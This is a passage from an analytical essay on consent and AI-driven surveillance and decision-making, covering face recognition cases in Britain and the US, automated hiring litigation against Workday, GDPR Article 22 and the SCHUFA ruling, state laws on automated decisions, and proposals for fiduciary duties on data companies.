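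The courts have asked whether clear rules limit how police use face recognition. Ed Bridges, from Cardiff, brought a case against South Wales Police after its cameras had probably scanned him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also done too little to check its software for bias by race or sex. But the court didn't rule that police needed anyone's consent, or that Parliament had to pass a special law first.

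The Metropolitan Police in London later wrote narrower rules, which the High Court upheld on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), police may use live face recognition only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. One claimant, Shaun Thompson, volunteers with a group that supports young people in areas affected by violence. In February 2024 the system scanned him without his agreement and matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

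The ruling is narrow because Thompson and his fellow claimant, Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion. They did not ask the court to decide whether scanning crowds is proportionate to what it achieves. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that they intended to appeal.

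The Metropolitan Police reported scanning about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025. The cameras raised 2,077 alerts and led to 962 arrests, or roughly one arrest for every 3,300 faces. The force counted ten false alerts, a very low rate, but eight of the people were Black. Newer government figures show that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. It gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the arrests are much better evidence of the cameras' effect than the fall in crime.

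The same announcement, on 4 November, proposed a specific law under which police could use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules, and shops would get their own legal code. Page (2026), in *Two cameras two rules*, had argued that reform should cover shops too, since both kinds of camera scan people in public places. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics, broadly supports the plans. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses and notes that the bill has not yet reached Parliament. The EU has already banned some police uses of live face recognition.

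The list of purposes may grow. The Home Office is considering live face recognition at transport hubs to enforce immigration law, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). Accepting cameras being used to find rapists doesn't mean accepting their use to find people with visa problems, and a pedestrian cannot agree to one use and refuse the other.

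*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes consent assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the affected public hear evidence and decide on everyone's behalf whether to allow a use of data, and on what conditions. An assembly in Croydon could accept cameras for violent crime and reject them for immigration checks, and its members would have time to understand the question. This is a promising way to decide when individuals can't give permission themselves, but calling it "consent" stretches the word. A resident who voted against the cameras, or who was never selected for the assembly, would still walk past them. The assembly's authority over her would come from having made a fair public decision, which is the same basis Parliament claims for its authority.

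### Face scans at American airports

Asking for consent is practical at an airport checkpoint, because each traveller stands in front of an officer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers in the United States, photographs travellers at many checkpoints and compares each photograph with the one on the traveller's identity document. The TSA says that the scan is optional, and that travellers who decline keep their place in the queue while an officer checks their document by eye. Under this stated policy, refusing is easier than almost anywhere else AI examines people.

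Many travellers don't know this. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined a separate scheme that the border agency runs for international flights and found that some notices were missing, hard to see or out of date. At Las Vegas airport, one sign said the agency would keep citizens' photographs for up to 14 days, and another said 12 hours.

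Most of the evidence from TSA checkpoints comes from travellers' own accounts. US senator Jeff Merkley told the Washington Post in 2023 that an officer had warned him that declining a face scan would cause a significant delay, but that it caused none. *Comply to Fly?* (2025), by the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League, is based on reports from passengers. Many said nobody had told them they could refuse, and some who refused described hostile officers. People with a complaint are more likely to submit a report, so we can't tell from the reports how often this happens. Testers could find out by going through a sample of checkpoints, noting whether anyone mentions the choice, and then declining.

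Even a false warning of delay can invalidate consent. If an officer tells a traveller with forty minutes to catch her flight that refusing a face scan will delay her, she may agree because she thinks she would otherwise miss the flight. Like Colburn's bank manager, she gives in to a threat that isn't real.

Supporters of the scans point to speed and security. Lufthansa said in 2018 that face scans had let it board about 350 people at Los Angeles in 20 minutes, roughly half the usual time. The border agency says face comparison has caught more than 2,000 impostors among several hundred million travellers. Most passengers may well prefer a quick scan, which is a reason to ask them openly. An officer can say "You can have a photo or I can check your card" in a few seconds, and those who want speed will choose the photo.

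Since 26 December 2025, US rules have let border officers photograph almost all non-citizens when they enter and leave the country. Non-citizens have no right to decline, though citizens may still ask for a manual check. The government relies on its power over the border, not on consent, so a sign inviting foreign travellers to consent would be misleading.

### Written consent in Illinois

Illinois has taken the requirement to ask more seriously than any other American state. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, before a private company collects a person's fingerprint or a scan of her face geometry, it must tell her in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get her written release. If it doesn't, she can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a mother sue the Six Flags theme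 park company over her teenage son's thumbprint without showing harm beyond the violation itself. The Gmail users in California, by contrast, lost the first round of their case because they couldn't show such harm.

The threat of such suits has changed what companies do. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about software that suggested names for faces in photographs. In 2021 it shut the system down and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of pictures copied from the web, agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to most private businesses in the United States. Most of the people in those pictures had never heard of Clearview, so they could not have protected themselves by reading its terms.

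The damages could also become very large. In 2023 the court ruled, in a case about the White Castle restaurant chain, that every scan was a separate violation, and the company estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. An employee who scanned her finger twice a day for 250 days could previously have claimed $1,000 for each of the 500 scans, or $500,000, and can now claim $1,000. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release, which makes consent easier to collect and more like clicking a cookie banner.

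The Illinois law works almost as a ban on face recognition in shops, because no shop can get a signature from everyone who approaches its door and the act has no exception for violent customers. Shops in Australia can't ask everyone either, but they may be allowed to scan customers without consent if the danger is serious enough. The Illinois rule protects customers better, but staff in a store like those in the Bunnings case would lose a tool that the tribunal found effective.

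The act gives employees much less protection at work. Its definition of a written release includes one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so an employer can lawfully tell her to sign or leave. If she has no other acceptable job, her signature is no more voluntary than that of the cannery worker who accepts the dangerous machine. The act also exempts state and local government, so it doesn't cover police cameras.

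### Camera glasses and strangers

Private individuals become operators when they wear glasses with a built-in camera. Meta sells such glasses with Ray-Ban, and a small light on the frame shows when the wearer is recording. The light gives notice, like the sign at a shop door, but a stranger has to spot it on a moving face and know what it means. In 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was charging customers $60 to disable the light.

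Recording becomes more serious when software can name the people in the picture. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's glasses to a public face search engine and a language model. They could look at strangers on the underground and learn their names, and sometimes their addresses, within a minute or two. They kept the code private, but anyone could get all the parts they used. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta itself was planning to add face recognition to the glasses.

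As with Muse Image, the product exposes people who did not choose it, and the wearer's agreement to the terms does not cover them. Bystanders also can't avoid the camera by turning back at the door, as a wary shop customer can, because it moves with the wearer and they may meet it at work, on a bus or at a friend's house.

Illinois law covers some of this, since the act applies to individuals as well as companies, but it regulates scans of face geometry and not ordinary photographs. A wearer may therefore film a stranger without breaching it, but using software to make a template of the stranger's face would require her written release. Amazon's Ring has chosen not to offer its feature that recognises visitors at the front door in Illinois.

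Some wearers have a strong claim to such a feature. A blind woman might want her glasses to tell her when a friend comes into the room, and her friends might gladly consent to having their faces on her list. But the glasses would still have to make a template of each stranger's face to check whether it matched one on the list. They could delete those templates at once, keep everything on the device and scan only when she asks who is there. Each stranger would then lose very little, though he still wouldn't have agreed to it.

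## Automated decisions about jobs, credit and benefits

When an employer, a lender or a benefits office uses software to assess someone, she can miss out on a job or a loan, or lose her income, whereas a scan by someone's glasses may do a stranger no harm. Unlike most passers-by, she has applied for something. She may even have ticked a box about automated processing, but she often couldn't have applied without ticking it.

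### One application, step by step

Suppose a 52-year-old bookkeeper who has been out of work for a year wants to apply for a job at an insurance company. The company's website links to a software supplier's application platform. If she refuses to use the platform, she can't apply.

A job applicant uploads her CV, and software grades how well her skills match the advertisement. Nobody asks her about this, and the page may not mention it, so she has no opportunity to refuse. If she finds it mentioned in the privacy notice, she can refuse only by giving up the application.

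The company then invites her to take a timed online test. This time it actually asks her, but it will probably drop her if she declines. If she needs a different format because of a disability, she has to disclose it to an employer that has never met her.

A recruiter opens a list of job applicants, each graded by an automated system. One applicant, a bookkeeper, doesn't know her grade and can't ask the recruiter to read her CV before looking at the grade. Depending on where she lives, she may be able to ask for a person to review the decision, but only after she receives a rejection email.

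Refusing once costs her one job she might not have got anyway, but refusing every time costs far more. More than 80% of US employers use some form of AI screening, according to a Reuters figure in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Suppose each application has a 2% chance of leading to an offer, independently of the others. If she sends 100, her chance of at least one offer is

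1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If she avoids the 80 employers that use AI, it falls to

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The 2% is invented, and the 80% may be too high for the kind of screening she wants to avoid. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports on a lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software. Workday says that 112 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had turned on one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 had not, though some of those 500 may use other suppliers' tools. If only a fifth of employers screened applicants with AI, and she knew which ones, she could avoid them all and still have about an 80% chance of an offer.

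### The employer is the user

The insurance company is both the deployer and the user, because it chose the system and its recruiter operates it. The bookkeeper is an affected person. Workday told the court that its customers may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its many features, controls that applicants do not have.

Deference to users is usually a good quality in an AI assistant. If the bookkeeper asks a chatbot to shorten her covering letter, it should shorten it the way she wants. In a hiring tool, the same quality serves the employer. If the insurer wants people without gaps in their employment history, a system that follows its wishes will mark her down for her year out of work. She may want a chance to explain the gap, but the system has no reason to take that into account.

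The insurer's interests overlap with the applicant's, since it wants to hire a good bookkeeper and a tool that helps it do so can also benefit good applicants. But a screening mistake harms her far more than the insurer. If the tool wrongly rejects her and nine other applicants are excellent, the insurer hires one of them and loses almost nothing, while she loses the job. Even where their interests coincide, she hasn't consented to the screening. Discrimination law limits how an employer may use screening software, but those limits protect her whether or not she agreed to it.

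### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its platform and got none of them, often being rejected within minutes. He did not sue the employers, but the court let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that it had acted as their agent.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes Candidate Skills Match, one of Workday's tools. The tool extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless it can't produce a score. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, because its system can't reject an applicant without some participation by the employer. Judge Rita Lin replied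 that Mobley's claim doesn't depend on automatic rejection. He alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. Software can have that effect by influencing a decision that a person makes.

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join his age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that he had to meet only a "low bar" at that stage. Sellers reports that in June 2026 Lin let most of the disputed claims go ahead, including one that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that by September the plaintiffs were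 also seeking class-action status.

On 10 November Workday asked the judge to refuse that request and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says that it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and that for the overwhelming majority of the group "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminate.

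Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had turned on the disputed features. This may help Workday show that the AI didn't cause the rejections, but it also means that applicants can't tell from an employer's response whether AI assessed them. Like the Gmail users, they are trying to prove what a system did with their information when the companies hold the records. If an applicant can't establish that after three years of litigation, she couldn't have consented to it when she applied.

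### Blind and low-vision job seekers

For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues interviewed 17 people, ten of them unemployed, between June and September 2024. Several had tried to work out what employers' software was selecting for. One pasted job advertisements into a word-cloud generator and put the most frequent words in the covering letter. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for.

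Some participants didn't use AI tools in their job search. One avoided them on principle, saying, "I would rather them not use AI technology to screen me either." This participant feared that software would reject applicants who said they didn't drive, but a human might still call them for an interview.

The researchers call this "strategic refusal", but participants were mostly declining AI help with their own applications. That didn't stop employers from screening the applications, and employers wouldn't learn that anyone had refused. Another participant noticed the difference and said that job sites had long contained matching algorithms that users hadn't asked for.

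Imteyaz and colleagues point out that it is often hard to tell whether these job seekers are refusing a tool or being excluded from it, because some of the tools they turn down were never fully accessible to them. One participant relied on LinkedIn because a rival job site worked badly with her screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud. Suppose such barriers had already cut the bookkeeper's 100 possible applications to 30. Avoiding the 80% of employers that use AI would then leave six applications and about an 11% chance of an offer.

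The study doesn't show how often screening software rejects blind applicants, because participants inferred what the software did from fast rejections and silence, and the researchers didn't speak to employers. Most participants were fairly comfortable with technology, so people who are less comfortable with it may have even more difficulty.

### Apparent choices

Someone who opens the platform, uploads a CV and takes a test appears to have made several choices. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that such outward signs can hide a lack of real choice. Ji borrows two terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person *opts* when she knowingly makes a decision that will change her life and be hard to reverse. She *drifts* when inertia or procedure carries her into a new life without her confronting the decision. According to Ji, AI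 systems can lead people to drift by ranking and recommending, while each step still looks voluntary.

The argument is right that an employer can't tell from a completed application whether the applicant welcomed the screening or merely put up with it, just as Microsoft couldn't tell from a renewal whether a subscriber wanted Copilot. But "illusion" is the wrong word for many applicants. One of the blind and low-vision job seekers called AI hiring "dystopian" and had no illusion of choosing it. If anyone is mistaken, it's the employer or regulator who takes the submitted form as agreement. Ji's account fits better when AI shapes what someone wants, as when a student picks a career because a system presents it as the safe one.

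Ji offers no data, and the claim is hard to test because Ji says the illusion can arise even when people have plenty of options and feel no pressure. An employer could test a narrower version by randomly offering half its applicants a choice between AI screening and a human reader, with the same deadline and the same share of places for each route. If hardly anyone chose the human reader, most applicants probably didn't mind the software. If many chose the human, their earlier applications showed only that they had no alternative. The employer would also have to ask applicants whether they believed the routes were equal, since some might stay with the software for fear of looking difficult.

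### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if she gives explicit consent, for example in a signed statement. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, she can still give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

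Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 was a ban or a right to object. A right to object would work as an opt-out, letting a company automate decisions about anyone who had not complained, while a ban would require the company to have an exception before it started. Luca Tosoni argued for a right to object in *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions* (2021). The text gives him some support, since the article refers to a right and appears among other individual rights. Data protection authorities preferred to read it as a ban. The consent exception supports them, because a company would hardly need explicit consent if a person's silence were already enough.

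The EU's Court of Justice sided with the authorities in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA to tell her more about the score and to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her roughly how its scoring worked but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

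The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender could say a person had made the decision, and the agency, which alone knew how the score worked, could say it had decided nothing. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

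SCHUFA's defence was much like Workday's. In Europe, a supplier that grades CVs might now have to justify its grades if recruiters interview only people marked "strong" or "good". Under the ruling, whether the ban applies depends on how far people defer to a system's output, so a bank escapes it if staff reconsider each case rather than merely approve the score.

### Consent to an employer or a public office

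European regulators doubt that the consent exception gives the bookkeeper any control over whether an employer may automate its decision. In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB calls it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of "current or future employees", who can rarely refuse without fearing the consequences. It also says that public authorities can seldom rely on consent, because people often have no realistic alternative to dealing with them.

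These doubts concern what happens to people who refuse, and the guidelines allow consent where refusing has no adverse consequences. A company may ask staff to appear in a film about the office if those who decline can work at other desks that day. A town may ask residents whether they want emails about roadworks if it also publishes the news on its website. Applicants for jobs or housing benefit can rarely refuse without adverse consequences, so their consent may well fail Olsaretti's test of voluntariness.

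Employers may therefore turn to the contract exception. EU regulators accept in their guidance that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. As in the Bunnings case, the large number of people involved helps to justify proceeding without their consent.

Britain has largely dropped the ban. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. For other data, an organisation may automate a significant decision on almost any legal ground. It must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This spares British employers from collecting consent that regulators wouldn't accept as genuine. But they also no longer have to justify automation before they begin, and a rejected applicant has to know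 her rights and use them.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would make a smaller change in the same direction by letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### California's opt-out and Colorado's notice

Two American states will start applying rules on automated decisions on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them:

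| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that substantially replace human decision-making | Those whose output materially influences a decision |
| Who must comply | Businesses above certain thresholds | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits |
| Public benefits | Outside the rules | Within the rules |
| Notice beforehand | How the system works and how to opt out | That the organisation uses such a system |
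| Opt-out | Yes, with exceptions | None |
| After a bad result | Information about how the system reached its output | An explanation, correction of wrong facts and limited human review |

California's rules will seldom give the bookkeeper the opt-out she seems to need. They don't apply if a recruiter who understands the tool's grade considers it with the other relevant information and has the power to reject it. Otherwise, the employer can offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out. It doesn't have to offer either if it uses the tool only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the tool does this without unlawful discrimination. Hiring tools that fail this last condition are mostly ones that don't work or that discriminate, and she needs protection from them whether or not she opts out.

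Colorado passed a stricter law in 2024, which required organisations using AI to take steps against discrimination. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), and the state replaced it in May with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Under the new law, an employer can give notice with a prominent public posting. If software influences a decision to reject the bookkeeper, the employer must explain the software's role within 30 days. She can then correct a wrong date on her record, but not the grade, because the right to correction excludes predictions and scores.

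She can also ask for human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that has rejected 499 people for one post may well say that reviewing them all doesn't meet that standard. Colorado's older privacy law lets people opt out of some automated profiling, but it doesn't cover job applicants.

She can't sue under the new law itself. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must first give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). His detailed rules were still in draft in October, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another year to comply. The Chamber's submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), quotes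 the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay the law's start date.

### When officials accept the score

Under all these laws, applicants depend heavily on a human reviewer who is willing to disagree with the software. Such disagreement can be rare, as it was in Poland's job centres. From 2014 the centres sorted every registered unemployed person into one of three profiles, a system that Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz studied in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). A clerk read questions from a screen, and software calculated the profile from the answers and the person's file. The profile decided what help the person could get, and people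 in the third profile received very little. Anyone who refused profiling lost their registration as unemployed, which many people needed for public health insurance.

Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The researchers found that clerks had little time, worried about having to justify a change to their supervisors, and tended to think the computer more objective than they were, so the low rate doesn't show that the software was nearly always right. If it was wrong in 10% of cases, clerks caught fewer than 6% of its mistakes, even assuming every change they made was correct. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because parliament had not set out in legislation what data the scheme could use, and the government abandoned it the following year.

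Experiments have found similar deference in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants also favoured it in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not recruiters filling a real post. Recruiters might take more care, but they also have more CVs to read.

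People may defer to human advice as much as to an algorithm's. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than identical advice from a human expert. The problem may therefore be less that officials place special trust in computers than that they are busy and are given a ready-made answer. Software makes this worse by repeating the same mistakes in every office.

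Officials also have a personal reason to agree with the score, because they can blame the system if it is wrong but have to answer for a mistaken override themselves. An employer or agency could reduce this pressure by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. It could also mix test cases with known errors into reviewers' caseloads and check how many they catch.

Colorado's law defines meaningful review better than most. The reviewer must have training, access to the evidence and authority to change the decision, and must not "default to the system output". But the definition doesn't require the reviewer to hear from the applicant. Ji makes a related criticism that researchers on human oversight usually study whether the professional judges well, and seldom whether the person being judged can question the decision. Article 22 does let applicants give their side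 where the organisation relies on a contract or their consent.

Hearing from the bookkeeper would also make the review more accurate. A reviewer who has only her CV and the grade of "low" has little basis for questioning that grade. If she can explain that she spent the year missing from her CV nursing her mother, the reviewer has information the software lacked, which is one of Lange's grounds for not deferring to the software.

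## Fiduciary duties for AI companies

A reviewer who listens to the bookkeeper still works for the insurer, and nobody in the hiring process has to put her interests first. Her doctor, her lawyer and anyone who manages her money must put her interests first, and the law calls them fiduciaries. If companies owed similar duties to the people who depend on their AI systems, they would have to treat those people loyally regardless of what those people had clicked, and it would matter less that clicks are poor evidence of consent.

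### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary's main duty is loyalty. She must act in her client's interests and not use her position for her own gain. She must also do the work competently (the duty of care), keep what she learns confidential, and tell the client whatever he needs to know to protect himself (the duty of candour). Solove notes on his blog, TeachPrivacy, that courts have recognised further duties to suit particular relationships.

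The law imposes fiduciary duties where one person depends on another's skill or judgement and can't check it. For example, a patient can't tell whether she needs the operation her surgeon recommends. A contract doesn't help her much, because she doesn't know what to put in it and couldn't tell whether the surgeon had kept to it. Fiduciary law therefore tries to remove the fiduciary's reasons for making bad decisions, so that nobody has to examine every decision afterwards.

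An English court applied this idea very strictly in Keech v Sandford (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market on behalf of a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, and the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and his profits, even though the child could not have got the lease anyway. The judge reasoned that if trustees could keep whatever they failed to get for their beneficiaries, few would try hard to get it for them. The child did not need to prove a loss or to have agreed to the trust.

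### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, wanted to extend fiduciary duties to digital companies. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), he wanted to protect privacy without breaching the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. Companies can argue that passing on information about people is speech. But nobody thinks a lawyer has a free speech right to sell a client's secrets, because the client revealed them in confidence. Balkin argued that people confide in digital companies in a similar way, so the state may stop those companies from using what they learn against the people who told them.

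He later set out duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty that were lighter than those of doctors and lawyers. He did not want to abolish advertising based on people's behaviour. In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill to impose similar duties, but Congress has not passed it.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

The proposal met little criticism until 2019, when Khan and Pozen attacked it in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Their best-known objection is that the directors of a company such as Facebook would have divided loyalties, because they already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders.

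Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, which would include a duty to users. Andrew Tuch, a corporate law scholar, agrees in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that the objection misdescribes corporate law. The company would owe the duty to users, and its directors would still owe theirs to shareholders. Many asset managers already have shareholders of their own and still owe loyalty to their clients. Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* that directors already have to look after how their company uses data, because misuse could get it into legal trouble. They owe that duty to the company, though, so users can't enforce it.

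These replies deal with the legal conflict but not the commercial one. In *Symposium*, a short statement of their case, Khan and Pozen point out that as long as only advertisers pay Facebook, it has little economic reason to put users first. A company in that position would try to do the minimum that satisfies the duty. Charging users directly doesn't remove the problem, since a company can also profit by selling its subscribers more than they want.

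Khan and Pozen also think the comparison with doctors and lawyers is poor. A doctor gives each patient an individual judgement and needs private information to do so. Facebook provides a communications network, and it doesn't need to track people across the web to deliver their messages. Balkin answers that the duties come from people's dependence on the company and its power over them, so the company need not resemble a doctor in other ways. The objection is weaker for AI assistants than for social networks, because a chatbot that someone consults about a rash or a dispute with a landlord gives individual advice and may need private details to do so.

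They also argue that clients in ordinary fiduciary relationships understand and approve the main terms, whereas surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook users didn't know the company classified their interests. This point matters more than the previous one for people who never chose a system, because if fiduciary relationships had to begin with informed consent, they couldn't help people whose consent is defective. But some fiduciary relationships begin without informed consent. Guardians owe loyalty to children who did not appoint them, and so did the trustee in Keech.

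Finally, they worry that a loyalty duty would distract lawmakers from reforming the market itself. They blame Facebook's business model and dominance for much of the harm, and fear "a premature abandonment of more robust visions of public regulation". Balkin replies that his model is meant to work alongside competition law, and nothing prevents a country from having both. The disagreement is about how legislatures would act in practice, and one that has passed a loyalty duty may well feel that it has dealt with the problem. But structural reform has been difficult too. As chair of the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, Khan pursued its case to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but the agency lost at trial in November 2025.

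Solove complains on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea too literally. He wanted to borrow concepts from fiduciary law and adapt them to privacy, not apply the whole body of law to websites. The LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* likewise treats the idea as a model for new statutes and notes that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under existing law.

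### A duty of loyalty over data

Richards and Hartzog (2021) develop such a model in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*. Balkin derives several duties from a comparison with the professions, while Richards and Hartzog concentrate on loyalty and base it on the risk that a company will exploit people who have exposed themselves to it. The company would have to act in the best interests of people who expose their data and online experiences, "up to the extent of their exposure", and could not design products or process data in ways that conflict with those interests. An assistant that reads someone's mail would therefore owe that person more than a weather site that knows their postcode.

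A bare duty of loyalty is vague, so Hartzog and Richards want lawmakers to add presumptions. For example, the law might presume that an assistant is disloyal if it recommends a product whose maker has paid for the recommendation. To rebut that presumption, the company would have to prove that the recommendation served the user anyway. In a later article, *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (2022), they name five areas that also need specific rules: collection, personalisation, gatekeeping, influencing and mediation. Gatekeeping concerns who a company allows to access people's data. Mediation concerns how it lets its users treat one another, so rules on it might cover an assistant that invites people to share their relatives' news.

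### Murky consent

Solove makes a duty of loyalty one part of a wider plan for consent. He thinks most consent to data use is "murky", somewhere between full consent and none, because people click to agree with little understanding and often under pressure. Privacy law usually treats consent as either present or absent, and allows a company to do a great deal once it has consent. Solove would let murky consent authorise only limited uses for a limited time, with a right to withdraw.

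He doesn't think the law should put its effort into making consent more genuine, because consent that looks better can do more harm. A company that infers agreement from silence knows its position is weak and may be cautious. A company with millions of recorded clicks may feel entitled to do as it likes, even if people clicked only to get rid of a banner. This is a conjecture about how companies behave, but a plausible one. Since he doesn't want the government to decide every use in advance either, Solove keeps the request for consent and weakens what a yes can authorise. A company relying on murky consent would have four duties:

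1. **Obtain consent appropriately.** The method should suit the risk. A notice may be enough for a trivial use, a riskier one needs opt-in, and a very risky one needs warnings or delays that prevent snap decisions. Trickery is never acceptable.
2. **Respect reasonable expectations.** A company can't make a surprising use acceptable by adding it to the privacy notice. Solove's example is training AI on people's data, which many would click to accept if asked.
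3. **Be loyal.** The company must put people's interests before its own. Solove thinks this would invalidate terms that make people give up the right to sue, unless arbitration left them just as well protected.
4. **Avoid unreasonable risk**, either to the person or to society. Someone may consent to become a firefighter but not to be put at risk by flammable products.

The second duty would have stopped Meta from offering strangers an image generator based on people's holiday photographs, but it may weaken over time. Solove defines reasonable expectations by common norms and practices, so once every email program has an assistant that reads people's mail, a court might decide that people should expect one. The duty would then protect people least from the systems that are hardest to avoid, and people would have to rely more on the duties of loyalty and reasonable risk.

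Companies could never be sure that their permission would survive a challenge. Solove intends this uncertainty, and says that using data under murky consent should feel "uneasy, like walking a minefield". It should make companies careful, but it also favours those with legal departments large enough to test the limits. Solove also says that the scheme will fail if regulators accept companies' own views of what is reasonable.

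Solove's duties amount to asking what people would agree to if they could give meaningful consent. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of reasoning in *The Original Position* (1973), writing that a hypothetical contract "is not simply a pale form of an actual contract" but no contract at all. Solove can reply that he uses the question mostly to limit what companies may do. Still, his scheme lets a company do some things to people who never really agreed to them. If that is justified, it is because the use is loyal, expected and reasonably safe. Murky consent is therefore closer than its name suggests to ordinary regulation combined with a request for consent.

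### Elvy's response

Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, welcomes most of the proposal but disagrees about how companies should obtain consent. Solove thinks contract law has no answers because it relies on the same fictions. Elvy replies that some American judges now look closely at what a customer saw on the screen, and require conspicuous notice of the terms and a clear sign of agreement.

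One of Elvy's examples is Sgouros v. TransUnion (2016), in which a man bought his credit score online. The text by the button he clicked was about letting the company obtain his personal information, so the court held that the click did not bind him to the company's contract terms. The court refused to presume that someone who clicks a box has notice of everything behind a link or further down the page. Elvy thinks such decisions could help define Solove's first duty.

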